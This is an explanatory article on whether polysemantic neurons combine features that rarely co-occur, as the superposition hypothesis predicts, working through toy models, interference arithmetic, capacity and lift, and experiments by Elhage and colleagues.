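# Do polysemantic neurons combine features that rarely occur together? Testing a prediction of the superposition hypothesis

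## Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. A well-known example is unit 55 of the layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The superposition hypothesis, a leading explanation of such neurons, holds that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. Some properties therefore have to share a neuron, which does little harm if they seldom occur in the same input. The hypothesis thus predicts that polysemantic neurons tend to combine properties that rarely occur together.

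The cat-and-car neuron first appeared in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesizing images that excite a chosen neuron. Many neurons gave images with a single theme, such as balls of various kinds, but this one gave cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) rejected the idea that the neuron detects some subtle look that cats and cars share, because the synthesized images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts instead.

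Polysemantic neurons were puzzling because the same network has many neurons with one clear meaning. Some detect curves of a particular orientation, and one detects dogs' heads from any angle. Olah and colleagues were working out how the network computes by reading the weights between such neurons. For example, a circle detector gets its input from curve detectors. This method fails when each neuron has several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations between meanings, and nobody can consider them individually.

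Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in GPT2-Medium, an early OpenAI language model, that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

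### Features, neurons and directions

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. A layer of m neurons turns each input into a list of m activations, which corresponds to a point in an m-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

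A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog's face" or "is French text". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three more exact definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat or car front" is one too, and the neuron in InceptionV1 has only one meaning. If only properties that humans can understand count, the definition excludes anything a network has learned that people don't yet grasp. They tentatively used a third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular, and it is also hard to apply in practice because the larger network usually doesn't exist. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most research falls back on concepts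 that people readily understand. Whether a neuron is judged polysemantic depends on that choice, because a neuron that tracks one unfamiliar property can look as if it tracks three familiar ones.

Much of the theory assumes that each feature has a direction in the space of activations. If feature i is present with strength fᵢ and has direction wᵢ, the activations of the layer are

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

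A later layer can read off how strongly a feature is present by taking the inner product of h with that feature's direction. A neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single feature, when one feature's direction runs along the neuron's axis and no other feature's direction has a component there. Several unrelated features have components along a polysemantic neuron's axis. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to several concepts and changing its activation also changes the network's behaviour in ways connected with each of them.

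Most features of interest are sparse, meaning they are absent from most inputs. For example, few photographs contain the front of a car, and few passages on the internet are in Korean.

In a layer without a nonlinear function, there would be no reason to examine single neurons rather than arbitrary directions. Multiplying the layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse can change the axes without changing what the network computes. The same is true of word embeddings and of a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

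With a ReLU, the choice of axes affects what a layer computes, because the ReLU acts on each axis separately. Take a layer with two neurons and the point (1, −1). The ReLU turns it into (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The experience reported in *Feature Visualization* is consistent with this, since random directions in InceptionV1 often looked interpretable too, though less often than neurons did.

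### More features than neurons

In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can all be perpendicular to one another. Superposition means representing more than m features by giving them directions that overlap. The number of directions that can be almost perpendicular, to within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so large spaces have room for many extra features. The overlap causes interference, because when a later layer reads one feature, it also picks up a share of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, because sparse features are seldom active at the same time and a nonlinear function can cut off small errors.

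If a layer of m neurons represents more than m features, some neurons must be polysemantic, because there are too few for each feature to have its own. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons in the strict sense and therefore no polysemantic ones.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition. A set of features is in superposition if every feature overlaps with at least one other, and if a single decoder can recover the value of each feature to within a stated error. The recovery requirement excludes a layer that blends cats and cars so thoroughly that nothing downstream can tell them apart, since such a layer has not stored two features.

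Olah and colleagues had already linked superposition to co-occurrence in 2020. They found that InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars in one layer and, in the next, spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. They wrote that a later layer can still retrieve the dog feature accurately as long as "cars and dogs don't co-occur".

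An imaginary case from Black and colleagues illustrates why the condition is needed. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces. Neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron for cars adds their activations and has a threshold that neither can reach alone, so a wheel activates it but a cat's ear by itself does not. But if a photograph shows a cat next to a dog, the ear activates A, the nose activates B, and the car neuron fires even though there is no car in the picture. The arrangement works only if cats and dogs rarely appear together, or if other neurons tell the cases apart.

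The 2020 remark gives a condition under which features can share a neuron, but it doesn't establish that training selects features to meet that condition. Olah and colleagues did suggest that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", but they based this on the network already having a pure car neuron and then mixing the car feature with others. They did not report how often cars and dogs appear together in ImageNet photographs. Barez and colleagues also consider superposition itself to be still a hypothesis in large language models, rather than an established fact.

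### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Part of the reason for that judgement is that a neuron can respond to unrelated features without any superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a case with two features and two neurons. Let "cat" have the direction (1, 0) and "car" the direction (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. Now rotate both by 45 degrees. "Cat" becomes (0.71, 0.71) and "car" becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features: the second rises for either, and the first rises for cats and falls for cars. (Activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, but adding a constant to both neurons takes care of that.)

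Anyone who inspected these neurons would call them polysemantic, but the two directions are perpendicular, since their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. If a cat and a car appear together, the activations are (0, 1.41), and the inner product with each direction is 1, the correct value for both features. The features don't interfere, however often they occur together.

A third feature would have to overlap with at least one of the others, because a plane has no third perpendicular direction. Shi and colleagues consider three features at angles of 120 degrees. When only one is active, a ReLU can remove the errors in the other two readings and recovery is perfect. When all three are active with equal strength, they cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as for an input that contains none of them. So co-occurrence matters a great deal when directions overlap. The prediction about co-occurrence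 applies to neurons that are shared for this reason, not to neurons that only look shared because of where the axes lie.

Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that neurons are still polysemantic when features are perpendicular but not aligned with the neuron axes, yet for brevity it uses "more monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition".

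Training may leave features at an angle to the neurons, even though the ReLU favors alignment, because the benefit of alignment can be tiny. Misaligned features interfere with each other mainly on inputs that contain both. If both are sparse, such inputs are rare, and training noise or a penalty on large weights can outweigh the benefit. A network may also need to mix features for its computation. For example, a ReLU layer can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. A neuron that contributes to the first square responds to a large x and to a large y, although the problem has only two features and the layer has enough neurons for both.

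Sparse features complicate tests of the superposition hypothesis. Features that rarely occur together can share a neuron with little interference, even in a layer with enough neurons to represent each one separately. Finding that a neuron's features seldom occur together would therefore not prove that the network had too few neurons.

Features might also not be directions at all. Black and colleagues multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same factor, changing the activation vector's length but not its direction. With the activations scaled up, the network classified a picture of a cougar as a cheetah. If meaning depends on length as well as direction, one neuron may contribute to different features at different levels of activity, even if there are no more features than neurons. It is doubtful that this explains much. The change in classification was small, since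 both animals are big cats, and simple linear methods can extract a wide range of concepts from trained networks, which is why Barez and colleagues treat features-as-directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

The most extreme possibility is a code with no meaningful features. Suppose a layer numbers every item it has memorized and stores each number in binary, with one digit per neuron. Each neuron would then be active for about half of the items, with no common theme among them. Mathematicians use such constructions to prove how much a network of a given size can compute. The constructions often need more precise weights than training is likely to produce, so this kind of code remains a possibility in principle, most plausible where a network memorizes large amounts of patternless data.

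Bricken and colleagues found another case when they tried to build language models without superposition. They forced activations to be extremely sparse, in some models allowing only one active neuron at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain the result with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise divides its probability equally among three words. Its average cross-entropy loss (the usual training objective of language models, which penalizes a low probability on the correct word) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always divides its probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.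 Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The rest of the network cannot recover whether A or B was present, so this is not superposition. But A and B never occur together, so a survey of co-occurrence would count this neuron as evidence for the hypothesis.

Random initialization can also leave several features on one neuron, even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the polysemantic neurons in a trained network.

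A list of the things a neuron responds to thus leaves the cause open. Asking why it responds to those particular things might reveal more. If a network has to pack its features tightly and interference hurts its performance, training should tend to put features that rarely occur together on the same neuron. If features share a neuron for reasons unrelated to interference, there is no reason to expect them to occur together less often than other features do. Cat faces and car fronts seem to fit the first account, but so would almost any two sparse features drawn at random. Two independent features that each appear in one input out of a hundred appear together in only one out of ten thousand. A network also may not always benefit from avoiding interference. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct which words occur in a stretch of text, and found that overlap between words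 that occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", can help the reconstruction. It is therefore unclear whether the choice of features that share a neuron shows that training avoided interference.

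## Why sharing is cheap when features rarely co-occur, and what exactly is predicted

In the smallest case of sharing, two features have to fit into one dimension. Let x₁ and x₂ be on/off features, equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The layer stores the single number

h = x₁ − x₂

and a later layer reads x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is present, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, which is correct. If only x₂ is present, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1, also correct. If both are present, they cancel. Then h is 0, both readings are 0, and the squared error (the squared differences between readings and true values, added up) is 1 + 1 = 2. The average error is therefore 2 × P(both), where P(both) is the co-occurrence rate, the probability that both features are active on the same input.

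The network could instead store x₁ alone and always read x₂ as 0. This gives an error of 1 whenever x₂ is present, so the average error is P(x₂). Sharing is better if

P(both) < ½ P(x₂),

which means that x₁ is present in fewer than half of the inputs that contain x₂. Shi and colleagues work through this example for independent features with the same rate p. Sharing then costs 2p² and dropping a feature costs p, so sharing wins whenever p is below ½.

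The threshold changes if one feature matters more than the other. Suppose the loss multiplies errors in x₁ by I₁ and errors in x₂ by I₂. Sharing then beats dropping x₂ if the fraction of inputs containing x₂ that also contain x₁ is below I₂/(I₁ + I₂). If x₁ is nine times as important as x₂, the threshold is one tenth. Elhage and colleagues studied a version of this problem with independent features whose strengths varied between 0 and 1. They trained ten small networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance, and found fairly sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, sharing the dimension, and giving the dimension to the second feature alone.

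Another way to share is for the layer to store x₁ + x₂ and the later layer to read each feature as half of that sum. When both features are present, both readings are correctly 1. When only one is present, both readings are ½ and the squared error is ¼ + ¼ = ½. For two features that each occur in 1% of inputs, the average errors are as follows.

| | P(both) | Store x₁ only | Store x₁ − x₂ | Store x₁ + x₂ |
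|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Independent | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
| Always together | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

For independent features, storing the difference has one fiftieth of the error of dropping a feature. If the features never meet, it has no error at all. If they always occur together, it is the worst option, because they cancel every time they appear. Storing the sum then costs nothing: the network merges the two features into one, and loses no information because they never come apart. (If their strengths varied separately, the sum would no longer determine each of them.)

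Suppose the two features have the same rate p and co-occur at rate q. Storing their difference gives an expected error of 2q, while storing their sum gives p − q, so the difference is better when q is less than a third of p. With p = 0.01, that limit is about 0.0033, or 33 times the co-occurrence rate of independent features. Two features can therefore occur together much more often than chance and still be best stored in opposite directions along one dimension. Most of the reduction in error comes from the features being rare.

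The benefit of sharing also depends on the ReLU. If the later layer could only multiply h by a number and add a constant, x₂ would disturb the reading of x₁ whenever it appeared alone, even if the two features never co-occurred. Shi and colleagues calculate that for independent features, the best linear reading explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. The ReLU reading explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is about 99% at a rate of p = 0.01.

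Elhage and colleagues give two examples from neuroscience of how much co-occurrence can vary. An animal can reach for only one of several well-separated targets at a time, so a code for targets could tolerate extreme superposition. Visual neurons that represent spatial frequencies must also represent white noise, which contains all frequencies at once, so superposition there would cause constant interference.

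### Choosing which features share

With more than two features, the loss also depends on which ones share a dimension. Suppose features A, B, C and D each occur in 1% of inputs, and there are two dimensions that can each hold two features in opposite directions. A and B occur together in 0.2% of inputs, as do C and D, and all other pairs are independent. Dropping two features would give a loss of 0.02. Pairing A with B and C with D gives a loss of 2 × (0.002 + 0.002) = 0.008, while pairing A with C and B with D gives only 2 × (0.0001 + 0.0001) = 0.0004.

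A network that finds the arrangement with the lowest loss will separate features that often occur together, which is the basis of the prediction about co-occurrence. If A and C never occurred together, and neither did B and D, the error of the better arrangement would fall from 0.0004 to zero, a reduction only about a twentieth as large as the one from separating A and B. According to the theory, separating features that often co-occur reduces the loss substantially, but combining mutually exclusive features instead of independent ones reduces it only a little further. In a trained network, it should therefore be easier to find a shortage of neurons that combine frequently co-occurring features than an excess of neurons that combine features that never co-occur.

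### An example with non-negative neurons

The number x₁ − x₂ can be negative, so it cannot be the activation of a ReLU neuron. Neurons whose activations are never negative can still represent extra features if each feature uses a different combination of neurons. Four neurons have six different pairs, enough for six features:

- A uses neurons 1 and 2.
- B uses neurons 1 and 3.
- C uses neurons 1 and 4.
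- D uses neurons 2 and 3.
- E uses neurons 2 and 4.
- F uses neurons 3 and 4.

Each neuron's activation is the number of active features that use it. The later layer reads a feature by adding the activations of its two neurons, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. If only A is active, the four activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). The reading for A is 2 − 1 = 1. B, C, D and E each have one active neuron, so their readings are 1 − 1 = 0. F has no active neurons, so its sum is 0 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. All six readings are correct, although every neuron is polysemantic and carries three features.

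The code fails when two features are active at once. If A and B are active, the activations are (2, 1, 1, 0). The readings for A and B are then 2 instead of 1, and those for C and D are 1 instead of 0, so the total squared error is 4. A and F share no neuron, but if both are active, the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1) and all six readings are 1. The four readings for the absent features should be 0, so the error is again 4. No other way of reading the layer could identify the active pair, because B with E and C with D produce the same activations.

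In a layer this small, the total error is the same whether or not two features that occur together share a neuron. In larger layers, it differs. Suppose a layer has m neurons and one feature for every pair of neurons. If two active features share a neuron, that neuron's activation is 2, which is enough to cause a false reading for every other feature that uses it, and the total error is m. If they share none, the error is still 4. With 100 neurons and 4,950 features, for example, the errors are 100 and 4. (If the later layer treated readings above 1 as 1, the errors would be m − 2 and 4, so sharing would give the smaller error in layers with fewer than six neurons.) Superposition alone therefore doesn't imply that a neuron's features should rarely co-occur. For this kind of code, that follows only if each neuron also represents a fair number of features.

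Trained networks sometimes learn such codes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to pass ten features through five ReLU neurons, which form exactly ten pairs. They trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. When each feature was active in at most 4% of inputs, that network used a pair of neurons for every feature. These neurons only had to transmit the features. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied small networks that had to compute logical formulas, and also found overlapping sets of neurons in their weights. To compute "x and y", each neuron in a set calculates roughly ReLU(x + y − 1), which is positive only if both inputs are present. The overlap adds noise, but the result remains approximately correct if the overlap is small.

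Large layers can tolerate much more co-occurrence than the layer with four neurons. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, consider n on/off features in d dimensions, read by adding a constant and applying a ReLU. They prove that, with well-spread directions, the readings almost always identify the active features when up to about d/log n features are active at random. If the readings must be right for every possible combination, the limit falls to about √d. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, these limits are about 720 and 100, ignoring constant factors. Some combinations of active features are therefore much more harmful than a typical one. A network could benefit from directions for which the harmful combinations are ones that seldom occur, but if few features are active at once, the benefit may be too small to influence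 training.

### Positive and negative overlap

In both examples, the effect of one feature on the reading of another depends on the inner product of their directions. With the same directions used for storing and reading, the reading of feature i is

ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all other features and bᵢ is a constant. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

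Overlap is negative when wᵢ · wⱼ is below zero, as for x₁ and x₂ in the first example. If only feature j is active, it pushes the reading of feature i below zero, and the ReLU removes the error. Negative overlap does harm only when both features are active, because it makes both readings too low. With positive overlap, feature j alone produces a false reading of feature i unless a negative constant cancels it. The constant also lowers the correct readings, so the signal has to be larger. In the example with four neurons, the constant is −1 and the signal is 2.

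As features become sparser, inputs with a single active feature increasingly dominate the loss from interference. Elhage and colleagues wrote out the loss for such inputs and found that negative overlap adds nothing to it, while positive overlap adds error unless the constant cancels it. The loss therefore favours negative overlap between sparse features that rarely occur together.

Positive overlap can help when features often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas". Storing only their sum, x₁ + x₂, is the extreme case of overlap. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives a similar result for sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. With three concepts and only two learned directions, merging two concepts reduces the error if they occur together often enough. Trained toy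 models also tend to place correlated features side by side when there is no room to make them perpendicular.

The prediction therefore doesn't cover every kind of sharing. Features that rarely co-occur can share a neuron because they rarely interfere, but features that nearly always co-occur can also share one, since the network can merge them. Sharing is more of a problem for features between these extremes. An observer would probably describe a neuron with two merged features as responding to one thing, as with a "cat" neuron that responds to both whiskers and pointed ears.

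Surveys of neurons mostly miss negative overlap because they usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which reveals the features that raise its activation but not those that lower it. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) would look like a detector of x₁ alone. Two directions can also share a neuron without overlapping, as the rotated "cat" and "car" directions did when they shared both neurons but were perpendicular.

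### How much of a dimension does a feature get?

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a measure of sharing that works for any set of directions. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, and any overlap reduces it. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions, so capacity is a budget that the features have to divide among themselves.

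In the first example, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = ½, so the two features together use up the single dimension. In the example with four neurons, each direction has an inner product of 2 with itself, 1 with four other directions and 0 with the remaining one. Its capacity is 4/(4 + 4) = ½, so the six features use only three of the four available dimensions. The code wastes capacity because its directions have no negative components, which confines them to one part of the space.

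Scherlis and colleagues then asked how a network should divide this budget among features. Their model has fewer neurons than features and must compute a weighted sum of the squares of the features, which are independent. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. At the optimum, the most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. A feature shares if its importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold set by the size of the budget and k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1.

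For a feature that is active with probability p and whose active values are spread evenly around zero, the kurtosis k is 1.8/p, so it rises with sparsity. At p = 0.01, k is 180, and features can share even if their importances differ by a factor of almost 90. If features are active in 60% of inputs or more, k is at most 3 and no sharing occurs at the optimum.

This analysis adds an explanation of which features share, but not of which ones should share with each other. The formula squares the overlaps, so their sign makes no difference. And since the features are independent, no pair co-occurs more often than expected by chance.

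It is possible to see how dependence would enter. In the model's loss, the interference between features i and j is proportional to (wᵢ · wⱼ)² times the average of xᵢ²xⱼ². For independent features that average is 1. Suppose that two features become active together more or less often than chance, but that their signs and sizes remain independent. The average then becomes

P(both) / (P(i) × P(j)).

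This ratio, called the lift, is 1 for independent features, above 1 for features that occur together more often than chance, and 0 for features that never occur together. In this model, the same overlap causes ten times as much interference for a pair with a lift of 10 as for an independent pair. This difference doesn't determine the best arrangement, because dependence also changes another part of the loss, but it is a reason to look at lift as well as the plain co-occurrence rate.

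### Three versions of the prediction

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues required only that cars and dogs not occur together. Generalized to all neurons, this could mean several different predictions, some easier to falsify than others.

The weak version is that features sharing a neuron are rarely active together in absolute terms. Almost any pair of sparse features passes this test. If two independent features are each active in one input out of a thousand, they are active together in about one out of a million. Even if they always appeared together, they would do so in only 0.1% of inputs, and would pass a test that allowed co-occurrence in up to 1%. The weak version could still fail, because a neuron whose unrelated features were often active together would be hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing causes little interference. But passing gives hardly any reason to prefer superposition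 to the view that features share a neuron by accident.

The comparative version is that features sharing a neuron have lower lift than equally frequent features that do not share one. If sharing had nothing to do with co-occurrence, the two groups would have about the same lift. This makes this version more informative, but also harder to test.

Measuring how often rare features co-occur takes a lot of data. Two independent features with rates of 0.001 have a 37% chance of never co-occurring in a million inputs, so finding no co-occurrences would not show that they co-occur less often than chance. Estimating their lift to within about 10% takes around 100 co-occurrences, and hence around 100 million inputs.

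The result also depends on what counts as the same input. In a language model, two features may appear in the same article but never at the same token (the word or piece of a word that the model is processing), which is where they would interfere within a neuron. Two different words cannot both be the current token, so features for single words or fixed phrases often have a lift of 0, however the network represents them. InceptionV1 applies the same neuron at many positions in a picture, so a cat on the left and a car on the right may activate it at different positions without interfering.

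Researchers who survey polysemantic neurons could also find low lift merely because of how they chose the neurons. People call a neuron polysemantic if its features look unrelated, and unrelated features probably co-occur less often than related ones. The comparison pairs should therefore look as unrelated as the pairs that share a neuron.

Failing the comparative test would not refute superposition. In the basic toy models of Elhage and colleagues, all features are independent, and the networks represent more of them than they have dimensions. Every pair of features has a lift of 1, whether or not their directions overlap, so the comparative version is false of these networks even though they are in superposition. When features are independent, co-occurrence statistics give no reason for a feature to overlap with one partner rather than another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference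 Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that toy models trained on uncorrelated features show little consistency between training runs in which features overlap. A negative result in a real network would count against the idea that training sorts features by co-occurrence, but the network could still have more features than neurons.

Passing this test would not prove superposition either. The two mutually exclusive features that share a neuron in the model by Bricken and colleagues have a lift of 0 but are not in superposition. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes small networks trained on tasks such as computing absolute values, with enough neurons to solve the task exactly while giving each neuron one role. Even much wider versions that solved the task perfectly ended up with polysemantic neurons. A shortage of neurons could not explain low lift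 between features that share a neuron in such a network.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed finding a statistical test for superposition as an open question. They also asked whether networks can pack features more tightly when the features tend not to occur together. The comparative version of the prediction is relevant to both questions, but low lift alone cannot be the test they wanted.

The causal version of the prediction is that changing how often two features co-occur in the training data changes whether they come to share a neuron. An experimenter could keep the rate of each feature at 0.01, vary their co-occurrence rate, and train many networks from different random initializations at each setting. The individual rates are kept fixed because a feature's frequency affects how much capacity it gets. Since only co-occurrence changes, an effect could not be due to the features looking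 unrelated or belonging to different topics.

In the first example, raising the co-occurrence rate from 0.0001 to 0.002 should make the two features less likely to share if other partners are available. Raising it to 0.01, so that they always occur together, should make them likely to share again, because the network merges them. An experiment that compared only the two extremes could therefore show no effect, or the opposite of the predicted one.

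A positive result would show that co-occurrence affects which features come to share a neuron during training, but not why. If the reason is a shortage of neurons, the effect should fade as the layer becomes wide enough for each feature to have its own neuron; if it doesn't, some other property of training must be responsible. Such experiments are difficult with natural images or text, because changing how often two features occur together usually changes much else. They are easy in toy models, where the experimenter generates the features.

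## Toy models trained on correlated and mutually exclusive features

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on correlated and mutually exclusive features. They generated the features themselves, so they knew how often any two occurred together and could see which direction represented each one in a trained network.

Their basic network, the ReLU-output model, squeezes n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them. An input x becomes

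h = Wx

and the reconstruction is

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses it both to store the feature and to read it back. Training minimizes the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance. In the basic version, each feature is independently 0 with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. A feature's density is 1 − S, the fraction of inputs in which it is active.

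Elhage and colleagues created correlated sets by using a single random draw to decide whether a set's features were all active or all zero. The strengths of the active features varied independently. They meant these sets to represent bundles such as fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals, or windows and doors in pictures of buildings. An anticorrelated set was entirely zero with probability S, and otherwise had exactly one active feature, chosen at random.

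### Features that always or never occur together

With two correlated pairs and two dimensions, the networks made the features within each pair perpendicular. Suppose animals have fur and ears, and buildings have windows and doors. Fur can then lie opposite windows on one axis, and ears opposite doors on the other. An animal alone causes no error, because its features don't overlap and the ReLU removes the negative readings of windows and doors. Errors occur only when an animal and a building appear together. If each pair is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, the average loss is about 0.0017. If fur were opposite ears and windows opposite doors, the two features in a pair would partly cancel whenever the pair appeared, and the loss would be 0.033, or 20 times as high.

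With two anticorrelated pairs, the networks put the features within each pair in opposite directions. This arrangement produces no error, because the two features in a pair are never active together. Putting features from different pairs opposite each other would have produced an error of only about 0.0004 at the same 5% density, so the networks responded to a very small difference. But they had nothing else to learn and their data contained no noise, so a language model might not respond to a difference this small.

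Three correlated pairs are harder to fit in two dimensions. The networks arranged the six feature directions as a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. Six independent features would not form a hexagon. Neighbours overlap positively, which would normally cause false readings, but the members of a pair are always active together, so the overlap adds to a reading that should be positive anyway.

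When space is even tighter, the network merges the pair. If a and b are the strengths of two correlated features, it stores their principal component (a + b)/√2, the combination that varies most, and discards (a − b)/√2. This loses information, because the strengths vary separately. Elhage and colleagues varied the density of the three pairs and observed the following:

| Density | Merged pairs |
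|---|---|
| up to about 0.05 | none |
| about 0.05 to 0.15 | one |
| about 0.15 to 0.2 | two |
| about 0.25 to 0.5 | all three |

Above 0.5, the solution was close to that of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. This is likely because dense pairs are often active together with other pairs, so six overlapping directions cause more errors than three merged ones.

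The networks thus made correlated features perpendicular where possible. Otherwise, they placed them close together, and they merged them only when neither arrangement was possible. They made anticorrelated features interfere, with negative overlap where possible.

The preference for perpendicular directions also appeared in a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features. Directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so almost all the overlap was between features from different sets. Such pairs have much lower lift than pairs from the same set (1 compared with 20 at a density of 0.05, for example). This matches the comparative version of the prediction, though for directions rather than neurons.

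Training time can also matter. One network with three dimensions and two sets of three correlated features first learned a solution like that of principal component analysis. It then separated the features in several sudden steps, and ended with each feature opposite one from the other set. Other runs took different routes, but many seemed to move toward this same arrangement. If training had stopped early, correlated features could have stayed merged even though a better arrangement existed.

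These experiments changed only how features co-occur, and the arrangement of directions changed with it. They are good evidence that co-occurrence can cause a network to learn one arrangement rather than another. But Elhage and colleagues compared only features that always occur together, never occur together, or occur independently. Most pairs of features in real data lie between these cases.

### Equal weights without correlation

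In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two independent features in one dimension, leaving out the constant b. He found a solution they had missed. When both features are important and dense, their weights can be close to 1/√2, so the network stores something like the sum of the features even though the features are uncorrelated.

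Comparing three simple arrangements explains why. If both features have density p and equal importance, dropping one gives an average loss of p/3. Weights of 1 and −1 give a loss of p²/3, because errors occur only when both features are active. Weights of 1/√2 for both give p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss from opposite weights when p is above 4/7. At that density, independent features appear together in about a third of all inputs, so storing their difference often makes them cancel.

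The lift in this example is 1 at any density. Whether opposite directions are a good choice depends on the co-occurrence rate itself, and two independent features can co-occur often because both are common. Similar weights for two features do not prove that the features are correlated.

McGrath's solution may matter less in networks that include the constant. Such a network can drop one feature and always output that feature's average strength, which gives exactly the same loss as storing both features with equal weights. For sparse features, storing the two in opposite directions gives a lower loss than either option.

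### Directions without neurons

The ReLU-output model applies its ReLU only to the reconstruction, so the m numbers in h have no privileged basis and are not neurons. Elhage and colleagues could therefore rotate their solutions freely to make them easier to compare.

In the arrangement with fur opposite windows and ears opposite doors, the directions could be as follows:

- Fur is (1, 0) and windows is (−1, 0).
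- Ears is (0, 1) and doors is (0, −1).

After a rotation by 45 degrees, fur becomes (0.71, 0.71) and ears becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Before the rotation, the second number in h rose only for ears. Now it rises for both fur and ears, which always occur together. The two networks give identical outputs, so we cannot learn from the experiment which features would share a neuron.

If a ReLU were applied to each number in h, the first neuron would stay at zero for windows, so the network would need another neuron to detect them. Two features with opposite directions are therefore a poor model of the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, which activates for either cats or cars.

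### A model with real neurons

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gave them neurons in the strict sense. In one series, the network only had to pass features through. The hidden ReLU didn't help with this, and the network tended to avoid its effect, for instance by using positive constants to keep all the neurons active.

They therefore gave the network a task that requires the nonlinearity, which is to compute the absolute value of each feature. Features now range from −1 to 1 when active, and

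|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

so an exact solution uses two neurons per feature. A network with three features and six neurons learned precisely that. In the main experiment, there were 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before it. The 80 least important features therefore made up only about 1% of the total importance.

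All features in this experiment were independent and had the same density. Elhage and colleagues judged by eye how many features each neuron carried:

| Density | Average number of active features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | All monosemantic |
| 0.3 | 30 | Still monosemantic |
| 0.1 | 10 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | 3 | A small number highly polysemantic |
| 0.01 | 1 | More of them polysemantic |
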